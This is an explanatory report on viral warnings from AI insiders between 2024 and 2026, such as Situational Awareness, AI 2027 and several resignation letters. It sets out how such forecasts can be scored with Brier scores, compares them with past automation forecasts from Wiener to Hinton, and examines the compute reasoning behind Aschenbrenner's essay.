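# Viral insider warnings about AI: their track record and their influence

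## What is an insider warning, and how can its forecasts be scored?

Since 2024, a number of people who build artificial intelligence (AI), or recently stopped building it, have published essays, scenarios and resignation letters for the general public. They write that AI will soon match or surpass people at most intellectual work, and that mass job losses, a shift in military power or even human extinction could follow within years. Most of them have worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

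Some of these texts have reached enormous audiences. Jacob Coxon's X post announcing his resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 had over 150 million views two days later (Forlini, 2026). Not every view means that someone read the post, but even a modest fraction of that number is a mass audience.

Attempts to check the warnings get far less attention. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the first year of a scenario they had co-written with what happened. The post had 148 likes by mid-2026 on the blog of the AI Futures Project, their research group. Likes and views measure different things, so the two figures give only a rough idea of the gap. The State of AI Report, an annual review that does grade its own forecasts, states that "Most year-ahead commentary in AI is never checked." Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*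 opens with a similar complaint, that everyone calls progress fast but few people ask whether anyone predicted it.

### The texts

An insider warning is a public text in which someone who works or has worked in AI tells outsiders that large effects are near. Its predictions are practitioner forecasts, which are predictions that people who build or sell AI make in essays, posts or interviews rather than in surveys.

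The term "insider" covers people in several different positions. Leopold Aschenbrenner had been on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. By the time he posted the 165-page *Situational Awareness* (2024), he had founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), as Axios noted in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, though definitions vary. Daniel Kokotajlo had also left OpenAI when he and four co-authors published the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). Dario Amodei was still running Anthropic when he published *The Adolescence of Technology*. Kahn recommended that essay more for its remedies than its warnings in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI "will test" humanity* (2026).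 Matt Shumer heads a startup that builds on other companies' models. In *Something big is happening in AI* (2026), he admits he has "almost no influence over what's about to happen".

Resignations are a separate type of insider warning. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reports that Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, lists Coxon's post alongside several earlier ones, including those about Jan Leike's departure from OpenAI in May 2024 (6.1 million views) and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 (about 1 million). Lichtenberg also includes a July 2026 open letter with more than 1,100 signatures from AI company staff, though Nolan reports more than 1,300.

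| Date | Text | Author and position | Central claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | *Situational Awareness* | Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, founder of an AGI investment firm | "AGI by 2027 is strikingly plausible" |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | Kokotajlo and colleagues; Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher | In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027 |
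| January 2026 | *The Adolescence of Technology* | Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields could be one to two years away |
| February 2026 | Resignation letter | Sharma, of Anthropic's safeguards team | "The world is in peril" |
| February 2026 | *Something big is happening in AI* | Shumer, chief executive of OthersideAI | AI has taken over his technical work, and other desk jobs are next |
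| July 2026 | Open letter | More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies | The US government should support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development |
| September 2026 | Resignation thread | Coxon, formerly of OpenAI and Anthropic | AI companies are racing to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives" |

Superintelligence, in the table and in the texts themselves, means AI far more capable than any human.

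### Four kinds of claim

Texts like these mix four kinds of claim, sometimes within a paragraph:

- testimony, a report of what has already happened in the author's own work;
- capability forecasts, about what some AI system will be able to do, perhaps only inside the company that trained it;
- diffusion forecasts, about how quickly firms and people will take up a technology that already works;
- forecasts of social effects, such as changes in employment, security or politics.

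*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, makes a distinction that matches the three kinds of forecast. It separates when a capability first exists, when it is deployed, and when it measurably changes society. The review notes that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be correct, because they are predicting different events.

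In an invented example, an insider warns, "AI already drafts all my contracts. By next year it will draft them better than any junior lawyer. Within three years most firms will have handed the work over, and half of junior lawyers will have lost their jobs."

Checking the opening clause requires the author's files and preferably a record of how long the work took, because people judge their own productivity badly. Sarma and colleagues cite a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, in which experienced programmers used the AI tools of early 2025. The programmers believed the tools had made them 20% faster, but they were actually 19% slower. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the trial doesn't show how useful they are now, but it does show that sincere testimony can differ widely from measurement.

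To test the claim about drafting quality, senior lawyers could grade contracts without knowing who or what wrote them. For the claim about firms, a scorer would need surveys or usage records, plus a rule for what counts as handing the work over. For the last clause, the scorer would need employment figures and an estimate of what would have happened without AI, since law firms also cut junior staff for other reasons.

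Any of these clauses can be true without the next one being true. AI might win the blind test by the predicted date while firms hesitate to use it because of liability. Sarma and colleagues cite research finding that sector-wide productivity gains took two to four decades to arrive after American factories began to adopt electricity. They warn against assuming the same lag for AI, because ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months.

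Shumer's essay mixes testimony with forecasts. "We're not making predictions," he writes, and says that he and his colleagues are describing what has "already occurred in our own jobs". But he later writes that the capability for massive disruption "could be here by the end of this year", though he concedes that the effects will take time to spread through the economy. He also repeats Amodei's forecast that AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Shumer's experience at work is decent evidence for his testimony, but much weaker evidence about other occupations, such as accounting.

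### From a forecast to a score

A forecast can be scored only if it is resolvable, meaning that it has a date and a test that let other people say whether it came true. The State of AI Report aims for this by giving each prediction a named event, a threshold and a deadline of about a year. The 2023 report predicted that some group would spend more than $1 billion training a single model. The next year's report marked that as a miss, although spending on that scale followed soon afterwards.

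A tally of hits and misses leaves out how sure the forecaster was. Calibration measures how well stated confidence matches results, so about 70% of the things a well-calibrated person calls 70% likely should happen. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) gives an early example, using 85 rain forecasts from the US Weather Bureau. It rained after only about half of the forecasts that gave rain a chance of 80% or higher. The forecasts were overconfident but still informative, because rain was much rarer when they gave it a low chance.

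Brier also proposed a way to turn a series of such forecasts into a single number. In the version now common for yes-or-no questions, *p* is the stated probability and *o* is the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is the average of the squared gaps over *n* forecasts:

Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0 and a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. (Brier's original formula counts the gap for "rain" and the gap for "no rain" separately, so his figures run from 0 to 2 and are double the modern ones.)

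Suppose an author makes ten forecasts, each with 90% confidence, and six come true. Each success adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each failure adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The table compares that author with one who makes the same ten forecasts at 60%, and with someone who assigns 50% to every question.

| Stated confidence | Six successes | Four failures | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 × 0.01 = 0.06 | 4 × 0.81 = 3.24 | 0.33 |
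| 60% | 6 × 0.16 = 0.96 | 4 × 0.36 = 1.44 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 6 × 0.25 = 1.50 | 4 × 0.25 = 1.00 | 0.25 |

The confident author was right more often than not but still scored worse than if they had given every forecast a 50% probability. A forecaster who is 90% confident each time must be right more than seven times in ten to beat that score.

If a share *q* of the forecasts comes true and the author gives every one of them probability *p*, the score equals (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). With *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.6, the first term is (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09. This term comes from overconfidence, and it would be zero if the author had stated a probability of 0.6. The second term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which the author could have reduced only by telling the likely events from the unlikely ones. Brier wrote that a forecaster "is fooling nobody but himself" if he states only zeros and ones without the skill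 to justify them.

Forecasts of rare events should be compared with the base rate rather than with a coin toss. If such events happen one time in ten, a person who knows only that rate and answers 10% every time will score about 0.09. Of 69 graded forecasts in the State of AI Report, 33 were full hits, a rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. The report notes that most of its predictions concern unusual events, such as one particular acquisition collapsing within twelve months, so a hit rate near that of a coin toss could still reflect real skill. A reader cannot tell how much without an estimate of how often such events happen anyway.

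### Why essays resist scoring

Insider warnings rarely fit the formula, and their wording is often vague. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) quotes Coxon as writing, "These will soon be superhuman systems that can hack anything." "Soon" could mean one year or ten, and the sentence gives no probability.

Amodei defines "powerful AI" in detail, listing properties that include the ability to work alone for days or weeks on a task. He is less precise about timing, saying such AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away" or considerably further out. He sees a "decent chance" of the early date and a "very strong chance" of arrival in the next few years, but adds that nothing in the essay "is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood".

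The score depends heavily on the probability a grader assigns to a forecast's wording. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2027, a grader who reads Aschenbrenner's "strikingly plausible" as 20% will give the forecast a squared error of 0.04, and one who reads it as 80% will give it 0.64.

Authors have a reason to stay vague, because vague statements are more likely to be true. Eli Lifland, one of the writers of *AI 2027*, makes this point on the podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), but says it is still valuable to work through specific hypotheses, even when any particular one is improbable. A scenario with ten independent details, each 80% likely, has only about an 11% chance of getting all ten right. Failing it for one wrong detail would penalise its authors for being specific, so the fair method is to grade each detail separately.

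Even a forecast that states a clear probability may be hard to evaluate. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, Nolan reported. If humanity is still here in ten years, a forecast of exactly 10% will receive a penalty of 0.01 and a forecast of zero will receive none. A single outcome can hardly distinguish the two forecasts, and nobody can observe this event repeatedly.

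Many deadlines also haven't passed yet. *Situational Awareness, a two-year scorecard* (2026) rates three of eight Aschenbrenner predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. Half have no verdict, and "on track" is provisional. In the meantime, forecasters can be judged on shorter, well-specified questions, but Sarma and colleagues caution that good calibration on those may not carry over to a long and fuzzy question like the arrival of AGI, on which nobody yet has a record.

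A forecast's score also depends on the grader's decisions. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged predictions within categories first, and concluded that measurable progress in 2025 ran at roughly 65% of the pace in their scenario. A plain average of the individual predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the fifteen predictions concern computing power, where progress was closer to the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo give sensible reasons for preferring the lower figure, but another grader could defend a higher one with the same data.

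The two-year scorecard's one "wrong" verdict also depends on how broadly the prediction is read. Aschenbrenner expected openly available models to fade. On a broad reading, the scorecard marked this wrong because such models were only three to six months behind the leaders. On a narrower reading, the prediction still held because the very best models were proprietary. The scorecard acknowledges a selection effect, since the most concrete claims are the easiest to grade and the strategic ones may matter more.

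Authors also change their minds between publication and grading. By May 2026 Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had both retreated from their warnings about white-collar jobs, as Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs apocalypse prophecies*. A grader has to decide whether to score the original forecast, which most people read, or the revision. People still have to make such decisions when AI models do the grading. For *How did Leo do* (Harris, 2026), another evaluation of Aschenbrenner's essay, Claude did the substantive analysis and Google's Gemini looked for faults in it, but Harris wrote the prompts and chose the framing.

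## What became of earlier warnings about automation?

Warnings that machines will take over human work are much older than today's AI companies. Most of the deadlines in the essays and resignation letters published since 2024 are still ahead, but many of the older ones have passed, so anyone can compare those forecasts with employment statistics. Six warnings from between 1949 and 2016 are especially useful because well-informed people made them and many others took them seriously.

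### Norbert Wiener's letter, 1949

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In August 1949, after refusing to advise a large company on automatic control, he wrote to Walter Reuther, head of the United Automobile Workers union. The published letter, *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (1949), describes the system he would have recommended. A small, cheap, fast computer would read thermometers and photoelectric cells, turn shafts in response, and check the result with more sensors. Wiener expected this to "undoubtedly lead to the factory without employees", such as an automatic car assembly line.

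He guessed that a critical situation would arise in ten to twenty years, between 1959 and 1969. If a war forced industry to replace mobilised workers quickly, he thought large-scale industrial unemployment might come within two years.

Neither of Wiener's forecasts came true. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1946 to date*, 57.7 million Americans had jobs in 1949 and 77.9 million had them in 1969. Unemployment reached 6.7% in 1961 but was down to 3.5% in 1969, at the end of Wiener's twenty-year period. The Korean War began in 1950, and unemployment fell from 5.3% that year to 2.9% in 1953. A lenient grader might leave the wartime forecast unscored, since it assumed a crash programme of factory automation that never happened.

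Wiener was right that some factory workers would lose their jobs. More than a million did in the first wave of automation, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union, according to an account quoted in *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*. The same account dates the start of the decline in the number of American industrial workers to the 1960s, which is too early. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employees on nonfarm payrolls by major industry sector, 1962 to date* shows manufacturing employment rising from 15.5 million in 1962 to 19.4 million in 1979, before a long fall to 11.5 million in 2010. During the rise, some plants were laying people off while others were hiring more.

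Business took Wiener seriously. TIME's *Science* column described him as a prophet to whom "hardheaded businessmen" listened. His approaches to the unions never led to the joint planning he wanted, though Reuther returned to the subject fifteen years later.

### The "Triple Revolution" and the automation commission, 1964–66

From 1958 to 1963, the annual unemployment rate in the United States never fell below 5.5%, and many people blamed machines. The historian Andrew McGee's *Confronting Automation* describes an "automation panic" among the press and the public. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety* (2013), the economist Robert Heilbroner warned that machines were gradually making human labour itself redundant.

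In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum warning about automation. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the committee's word for computers combined with self-regulating machines. The signers included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the publisher of *Scientific American*. Very few of them worked with computers, so this was mostly a warning from outsiders.

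Most people depend on wages to buy goods. The committee reasoned that as machines replaced workers, those workers would no longer be able to buy what the machines could make. Sales would then fall short of what the economy could produce, and still more people would lose their jobs. The committee therefore wanted the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income, whether or not they worked. It also proposed public works, cheap housing and training 100,000 extra teachers a year.

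As evidence, the committee pointed out that output per hour had grown by more than 3.5% a year since 1960. It put the number of people who wanted work and had none at over eight million, twice the official figure. It calculated that private industry had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million new jobs between 1957 and 1962 "through its own efforts". The committee wrote that if computers spread through services as many experts expected, there would be "no significant job creation" in the private sector in the coming years.

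Private payrolls then grew from 48.7 million jobs in 1964 to 58.2 million in 1969. This growth accounted for more than three-quarters of all new payroll jobs, and manufacturing alone added 2.7 million. By 2025 private payrolls had reached 135.9 million, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Total Private* (2026).

More than 500 newspapers and magazines discussed the memorandum within about a year, according to the journal Modern Age. The dates don't support crediting it with the national commission on automation that Congress created that August. President Johnson (1964), in *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker*, had asked for such a commission on 9 March, thirteen days before the date on the committee's letter.

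The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress had fourteen members, including Reuther, the economist Robert Solow and Thomas Watson of IBM. Its 1966 report, *Technology and the American Economy*, separates the question of how many people are out of work from the question of who they are, which the public debate had confused. The members concluded that technology had a large influence on who lost a job and where, but that total unemployment depended mainly on how much people, firms and governments were spending. They wrote that technology "eliminates jobs, not work".

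Their argument rests on simple arithmetic. If each hour of work yields more output, and more people want work, the economy has to grow just to keep unemployment where it is:

growth needed = growth in output per hour + growth in the labour force − yearly fall in hours worked

The commission expected output per hour to rise by 2.8% a year and the labour force by 1.9%, while working hours had been falling by 0.3% to 0.4% a year. On these figures, the economy had to grow by a little over 4% a year to keep unemployment from rising. Between 1953 and 1960 it grew by only 2.4% a year, and unemployment rose. After 1960 growth averaged about 4.5%, and unemployment fell.

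The commission also looked for a sudden jump in the pace of technology. Output per hour had grown by 2% a year from 1909 to 1947 and by 3.2% from 1947 to 1965. But much of the increase came from farming, and the postwar rate excluding farming was 2.5%. The commission called this a real acceleration but found no "sharp break".

Another test concerned education. If machines had made unskilled people unemployable, a boom should have helped them little, but they gained the most. In 1965 unemployment fell from 7.6% to 5.9% among workers with eight years of schooling or less, and from 1.5% to 1.4% among college graduates. The commission compared the labour market to a queue, in which employers hire the applicants they like best first and reach the back only when they need many workers.

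Unemployment was down to 3.8% by the time the report came out, according to the blog Conversable Economist (2014). The commission was partly lucky, because the Vietnam War was adding to demand along with the 1964 tax cut. The Triple Revolution's signers had argued that military and space spending was hiding the true level of unemployment, so the late 1960s are an imperfect test of their view. The 1970s are a better test. By 1979, well after American troops had left Vietnam, 29.5 million more people had jobs than in 1964.

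The commission also published projections for 1975, which can be checked against Bureau of Labor Statistics payroll figures. Definitions changed a little between the two sources, so the table mostly compares changes since 1964 rather than levels.

| | Projection for 1975 | Outcome in 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Total employment since 1964 | +18.3 million | +16.5 million |
| Farm employment since 1964 | about −1 million | −1.1 million |
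| Manufacturing employment since 1964 | +14% | +6% |
| Unemployment rate | 3% (assumed) | 8.5% |

These are good forecasts for a recession year, apart from the unemployment rate. The commission had simply assumed that politicians would not let demand grow slowly again. It had also written that if unemployment crept up, public policy would be at fault and not technology, which made its central thesis very hard to refute.

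A reviewer in The New York Review of Books made a similar complaint in December 1966, writing that the government had appointed the commission "to exorcise the specter of technological unemployment". Reuther and four other commission members agreed with most of the report but regretted that it lacked a "tone of urgency".

### Herbert Simon's forecast, 1965

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, expected more from computers than the Triple Revolution's signers did, but he was far less worried. In a 1965 book quoted on AGIRecord, a website that lists old AI predictions, he predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work a man can do", but in 1985 no machine came close.

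Simon's forecast about jobs was much more accurate. In a letter to The New York Review of Books in May 1966, he called automation a "bogeyman" that distracted people from real problems such as poverty and the bomb. He pointed out that unemployment was below 4% and falling after half a century of rapid technical progress, and concluded that economic institutions, not technology, determine how many people have work. He was also impatient with the "criers of alarm" in Dissent's *The Automation Bogy*. By 1985, 107 million people in the United States had jobs, 36 million more than in 1965.

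Simon predicted that people would keep their jobs even if machines could do all of them. Nobody built such machines in the next twenty years, so his economic claim was not tested during that time.

### Bill Joy, and Frey and Osborne

Of the six warnings, Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000) most resembles the recent ones. Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote for the public in *Wired* magazine about technologies close to his own work, and he feared extinction more than unemployment. He argued that robots, engineered organisms and molecule-sized machines might copy themselves beyond anyone's control, and he wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work.

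Joy thought the breakthrough that would make molecular "assemblers" possible was quite likely within twenty years, but when that deadline passed in 2020, nobody had built a general-purpose one. He also expected that by 2030 people could build computers a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, and that deadline has not passed yet. The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence against his broader fear, because he gave no specific date for it.

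In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, "perhaps over the next decade or two". They and a group of machine-learning researchers first judged whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. Frey and Osborne then used a statistical model to relate those judgements to features of the work, such as the need for dexterity, originality or social skill, and to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations. They classed probabilities above 70% as high risk.

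Frey and Osborne's 47% figure was an estimate of what computers might become technically able to do. They explicitly did not predict how many jobs would be lost, but many readers took the figure as a forecast of job losses.

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected to treating everyone in an occupation alike. They used a survey in which individual workers described their tasks, and their estimate for the United States was 9%. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of automation, for example, but only about a quarter of these clerks reported doing their jobs without any group work or face-to-face contact. Both estimates predate modern language models, so the lower one isn't a safe guide to current AI either. The gap between them shows how much such estimates depend on whether researchers count occupations or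 tasks.

### Geoffrey Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, made a much narrower prediction. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. He added that it might take ten.

Hospitals and students did the opposite of what Hinton advised. Had they followed his advice, later shortages of radiologists would have been worse. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, Mousa (2025) reports that American programmes offered a record 1,208 training positions in 2025, that vacancy rates were at an all-time high and that average pay had reached $520,000. In *Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055*, Christensen and colleagues (2025) counted about 37,500 radiologists treating patients in Medicare,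 the public insurance scheme for older Americans, and projected that this number would grow by at least a quarter by 2055. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists estimated in its 2024 census that the country had 29% fewer radiology consultants than it needed.

Yet the technology did improve, and a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women shows how clinics can use it. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, software first scored every mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read most of them, and two read those with the highest scores. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

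*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports that AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the usual two readers, with no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though that difference could be due to chance. Interim results had shown that AI support cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

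This is strong evidence that AI can save skilled labour in one important task. But a radiologist still read every image, so the trial didn't test Hinton's claim that software alone beats a doctor. In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

The large saving in reading time did not put radiologists out of work, for several reasons. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time directly interpreting images. They also choose and supervise scans, carry out procedures, and talk to patients and other doctors. She adds that software often performs worse in a new hospital than in tests, and that regulators and insurers have been reluctant to let it work without a doctor. Doctors also keep ordering more scans.

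### Why the forecasts missed

The warnings failed at different points. Separating what machines could do from what happened to jobs makes this easier to see.

| Forecast | Did the machines arrive on time? | What happened to jobs? |
|---|---|---|
| Wiener, 1949 | Partly: computers ran some processes, but factories still needed people | Employment grew |
| Triple Revolution, 1964 | No | Private employment grew quickly |
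| Simon, 1965 | No | Employment grew, as he expected |
| Joy, 2000 | No assemblers by 2020; other claims still open | He made no dated forecast |
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Their two decades end in 2033 | They made no forecast of losses |
| Hinton, 2016 | In part, for some kinds of image | Radiologists remained in short supply |

Several of the warnings that proved wrong were based on the assumption that once a machine could do a task, the worker would have nothing left to do. Most jobs contain many tasks, and employers can rearrange them. The sociologist Daniel Bell, then a member of the automation commission, gave an early example in The New York Review of Books in August 1965. The US government was among the heaviest users of computers, yet a survey of 1,325,000 employees in ten federal agencies found that computers had displaced 1,628 of them in three years. Of those, 77% moved to another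 post at the same level and no more than 2%, or about 33 people, lost their jobs.

Bell acknowledged that this was an easy case because the federal government was expanding. That points to another mistake, assuming that customers want a fixed amount of whatever the machine makes. Chicago Booth's *Don’t Fear Automation…Fear the Minimum Wage* lists this assumption among the sources of the fear of automation. Suppose a machine lets each worker make twice as many widgets an hour. If sales stay the same, the factory needs half its workers. If a lower price triples sales, it needs 50% more workers than before.

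Demand does not always grow enough to preserve jobs as productivity rises. Union economists told Bell's readers that the car industry made as many cars in 1963 as in 1955 with 17% fewer workers. On American farms after the war, output per hour rose by 5.7% a year while output rose by only 1.4%, so the hours of farm work shrank by roughly 4% a year. Workers who left the farms could find jobs only because people were spending more on other things.

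Forecasters also overestimated how quickly firms adopt inventions. Frank Lynn's study of 20 major innovations for the commission found that the average time from basic discovery to commercial product fell from 37 years in the early twentieth century to 14 years after 1945. Edwin Mansfield's study of 12 innovations in four industries found that half the firms in an industry might take up to another 15 years to copy a new technique. Both samples are small, and software spreads faster than industrial equipment such as locomotives. But a hospital adopting diagnostic software still has to satisfy a regulator and decide who pays when the software misses a tumour.

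### Who did lose

National totals hide a good deal of harm. The number of American farmers and farm workers fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964. Some left for better jobs, but too many others, the commission wrote, "exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto", because they had poor schooling, lacked the skills needed for city jobs and often faced racial discrimination. Black workers were especially exposed because they moved to the cities just as factories were cutting the semi-skilled jobs for which they might have qualified. In 1964 the unemployment rate for non-white workers was 9.8%, about twice the rate for white workers.

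Coal mining employment fell by 46% between 1947 and 1954. Much of the loss came from competition with oil and gas rather than from machines, but the cause made little difference to a miner in a town with one employer. Howard Bowen, the commission's chairman, called Appalachia "evidence of our failure to cope" in a personal introduction to the report.

Economic historians describe a similar pattern in Britain's Industrial Revolution. Power looms ruined hand weavers' earnings over several decades, even as total employment grew. New jobs, such as those on the railways, could come too late to help older weavers, even if their grandchildren benefited. A warning that machines will end work for everyone can therefore be false while a warning to a particular trade or region is true.

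### Does a record of false alarms refute the new warnings?

Sceptics often reply to current warnings that people said the same thing before and were wrong. This argument is strongest when it rests on why the earlier predictions failed rather than how many did, because the reasons still apply. Jobs contain many tasks, cheaper services attract more customers, and firms take time to reorganise. Anyone who predicts a sudden collapse in employment should explain which of these no longer holds, and few of the people who gave the earlier warnings did so.

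Technical expertise also did not guarantee accurate predictions. Wiener, Simon and Hinton knew as much about their machines as anyone alive, but all three made mistakes. Wiener mainly misjudged the economy, Hinton mainly misjudged hospitals, and Simon misjudged the machines themselves.

Past failures alone, though, prove little about the next warning. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next attempt succeeds as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *s* successes in *n* tries, assuming that the tries are independent and that nothing else is known about them. With three failed warnings about jobs, from Wiener, the Triple Revolution and Hinton, the rule gives the next one a 1/5 chance of being right. Even after twenty failures, the chance would be about 5%. These figures are not reliable as real probabilities, because the cases are neither independent nor a random sample. People remember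 these warnings partly because they failed, and a list of false alarms would leave out correct predictions about farmhands or weavers.

The count of earlier warnings has a deeper problem, because even if machines eventually replaced most human labour, every earlier warning would still have been premature. The 1966 reviewer in The New York Review of Books illustrated this with horses. The number of horses in the United States had risen until 1910, when it reached about twenty million, and their working hours had been getting shorter. The reviewer imagined a national commission on horse employment in 1907 that studied the trend and forecast more good jobs for horses. Cars, trucks and tractors then made most horses redundant, even though the economy and the demand for transport kept growing.

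The reviewer didn't think people would suffer the same fate as horses, because people can vote, and a majority could insist on a share of what the machines produce. Still, what happened to horses shows that rising demand protects workers only while they remain the cheapest way to meet some of it. David Ricardo changed his mind in 1821 and reached a related conclusion, that machinery could do lasting harm to the labouring class.

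Whether AI differs from earlier machines therefore depends largely on how general it is. A mechanical cotton picker could replace a farm worker but could not do the factory or office job that the worker might take next. In *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, Richard Langlois (2002) argued that people would keep the work that calls for judgement in unclear situations, because it would remain economical to build machines that excel at narrow, well-defined tasks and are useless elsewhere. Large language models seriously challenge that view, since one system can write code, summarise a contract and answer a medical question. If a single model can also learn the new tasks that automation creates, displaced workers may have no better jobs to move to.

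Claims of generality have a poor record too. Simon made one outright in 1965. A year earlier, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution had repeated a statement by the Secretary of Labor that new machines had, on average, skills equivalent to a high school diploma. This was far from true of the computers of 1964. Current systems come much closer to such descriptions, but only measuring the systems themselves can show how close.

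Employment figures could eventually help settle whether AI differs from earlier automation. In the earlier episodes, displaced workers, or at least their children, moved into growing occupations. If AI is different in the way the recent warnings suggest, employers will use software to do the work in those occupations too, and human employment will fall even as spending and output rise.

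## How accurate has "Situational Awareness" been?

Leopold Aschenbrenner entered Columbia University at fifteen, graduated at the top of the class of 2021 and later joined OpenAI, which fired him in April 2024. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports his account that he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document and that OpenAI saw this as leaking sensitive information. The blog essay *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) reports that he also says he had sent the board a memo about security. He published *Situational Awareness* two months after the firing, while launching his investment fund.

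Aschenbrenner had recently been an insider, but he wrote that the essay drew on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip". Most of its numbers come from public sources, so outsiders can check them.

### From powers of ten to AGI

Aschenbrenner's method was to "count the OOMs", or orders of magnitude. One OOM is a factor of ten, half an OOM is a factor of about 3.2, and two OOMs are a factor of 100. OOMs add when growth factors multiply, so he could combine different sources of progress in one sum.

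Aschenbrenner began with the raw computing power that companies use to train their leading models. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 3,000 to 10,000 times as many operations as training GPT-2 in 2019, according to the Epoch AI estimates he used. Over the previous decade and a half, training compute had typically roughly tripled each year, mainly because companies spent more and chips became more specialised.

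Next he added the gains from better algorithms, which let a company train an equally good model with fewer operations. In image recognition, the number of operations needed fell by an average factor of about three a year from 2012 to 2021. Epoch AI had found a similar rate for language models, with more uncertainty. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the gains from algorithms.

| Powers of ten | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | Usual rate per year | Forecast, GPT-4 to end of 2027 |
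|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 3.5 to 4 | 0.5 | 2 to 3 |
| Algorithms | 1 to 2 | 0.5 | 1 to 3 |
| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 | 1 | 3 to 6, best guess 5 |

Four years at the usual rates would add four powers of ten, a factor of 10,000. Aschenbrenner's best guess was five, a factor of 100,000, which was more optimistic than his own trend lines. His best guess for algorithms was two, so the other three would have to come from computing power. He thought two from computing power was "very likely" but called three only "plausible".

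A third kind of progress, which Aschenbrenner called "unhobbling", came from making better use of a trained model. A model that fails a maths problem when it must answer at once may solve it if it can write out the steps first. Developers can also give it tools, such as a web browser, or train it further on people's ratings of its answers. On a set of METR's tasks, the same underlying GPT-4 model scored 5% without such help and nearly 40% with it. Aschenbrenner could not measure these gains on the same scale, so he left them out of the sum, but he suspected that unhobbling and better algorithms together made up "maybe even a majority" of recent progress.

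He considered GPT-2 roughly equivalent to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, so he reasoned that another equally large increase in effective compute might produce expert-level AGI by the end of 2027. He defined AGI as a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. Millions of copies could then work on AI itself, and he thought they might fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less.

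The analogy is much shakier than the growth rates. Researchers can count operations, but they have no scale for converting powers of ten into years of school. A critique in Lawfare objected that competent high-school students could drive, do arithmetic with long numbers and handle customer service, all of which the models of 2024 did badly or not at all. Some of those examples are now out of date, but the objection to the scale still holds, because a model can beat graduates in an exam and fail at tasks that most teenagers can do.

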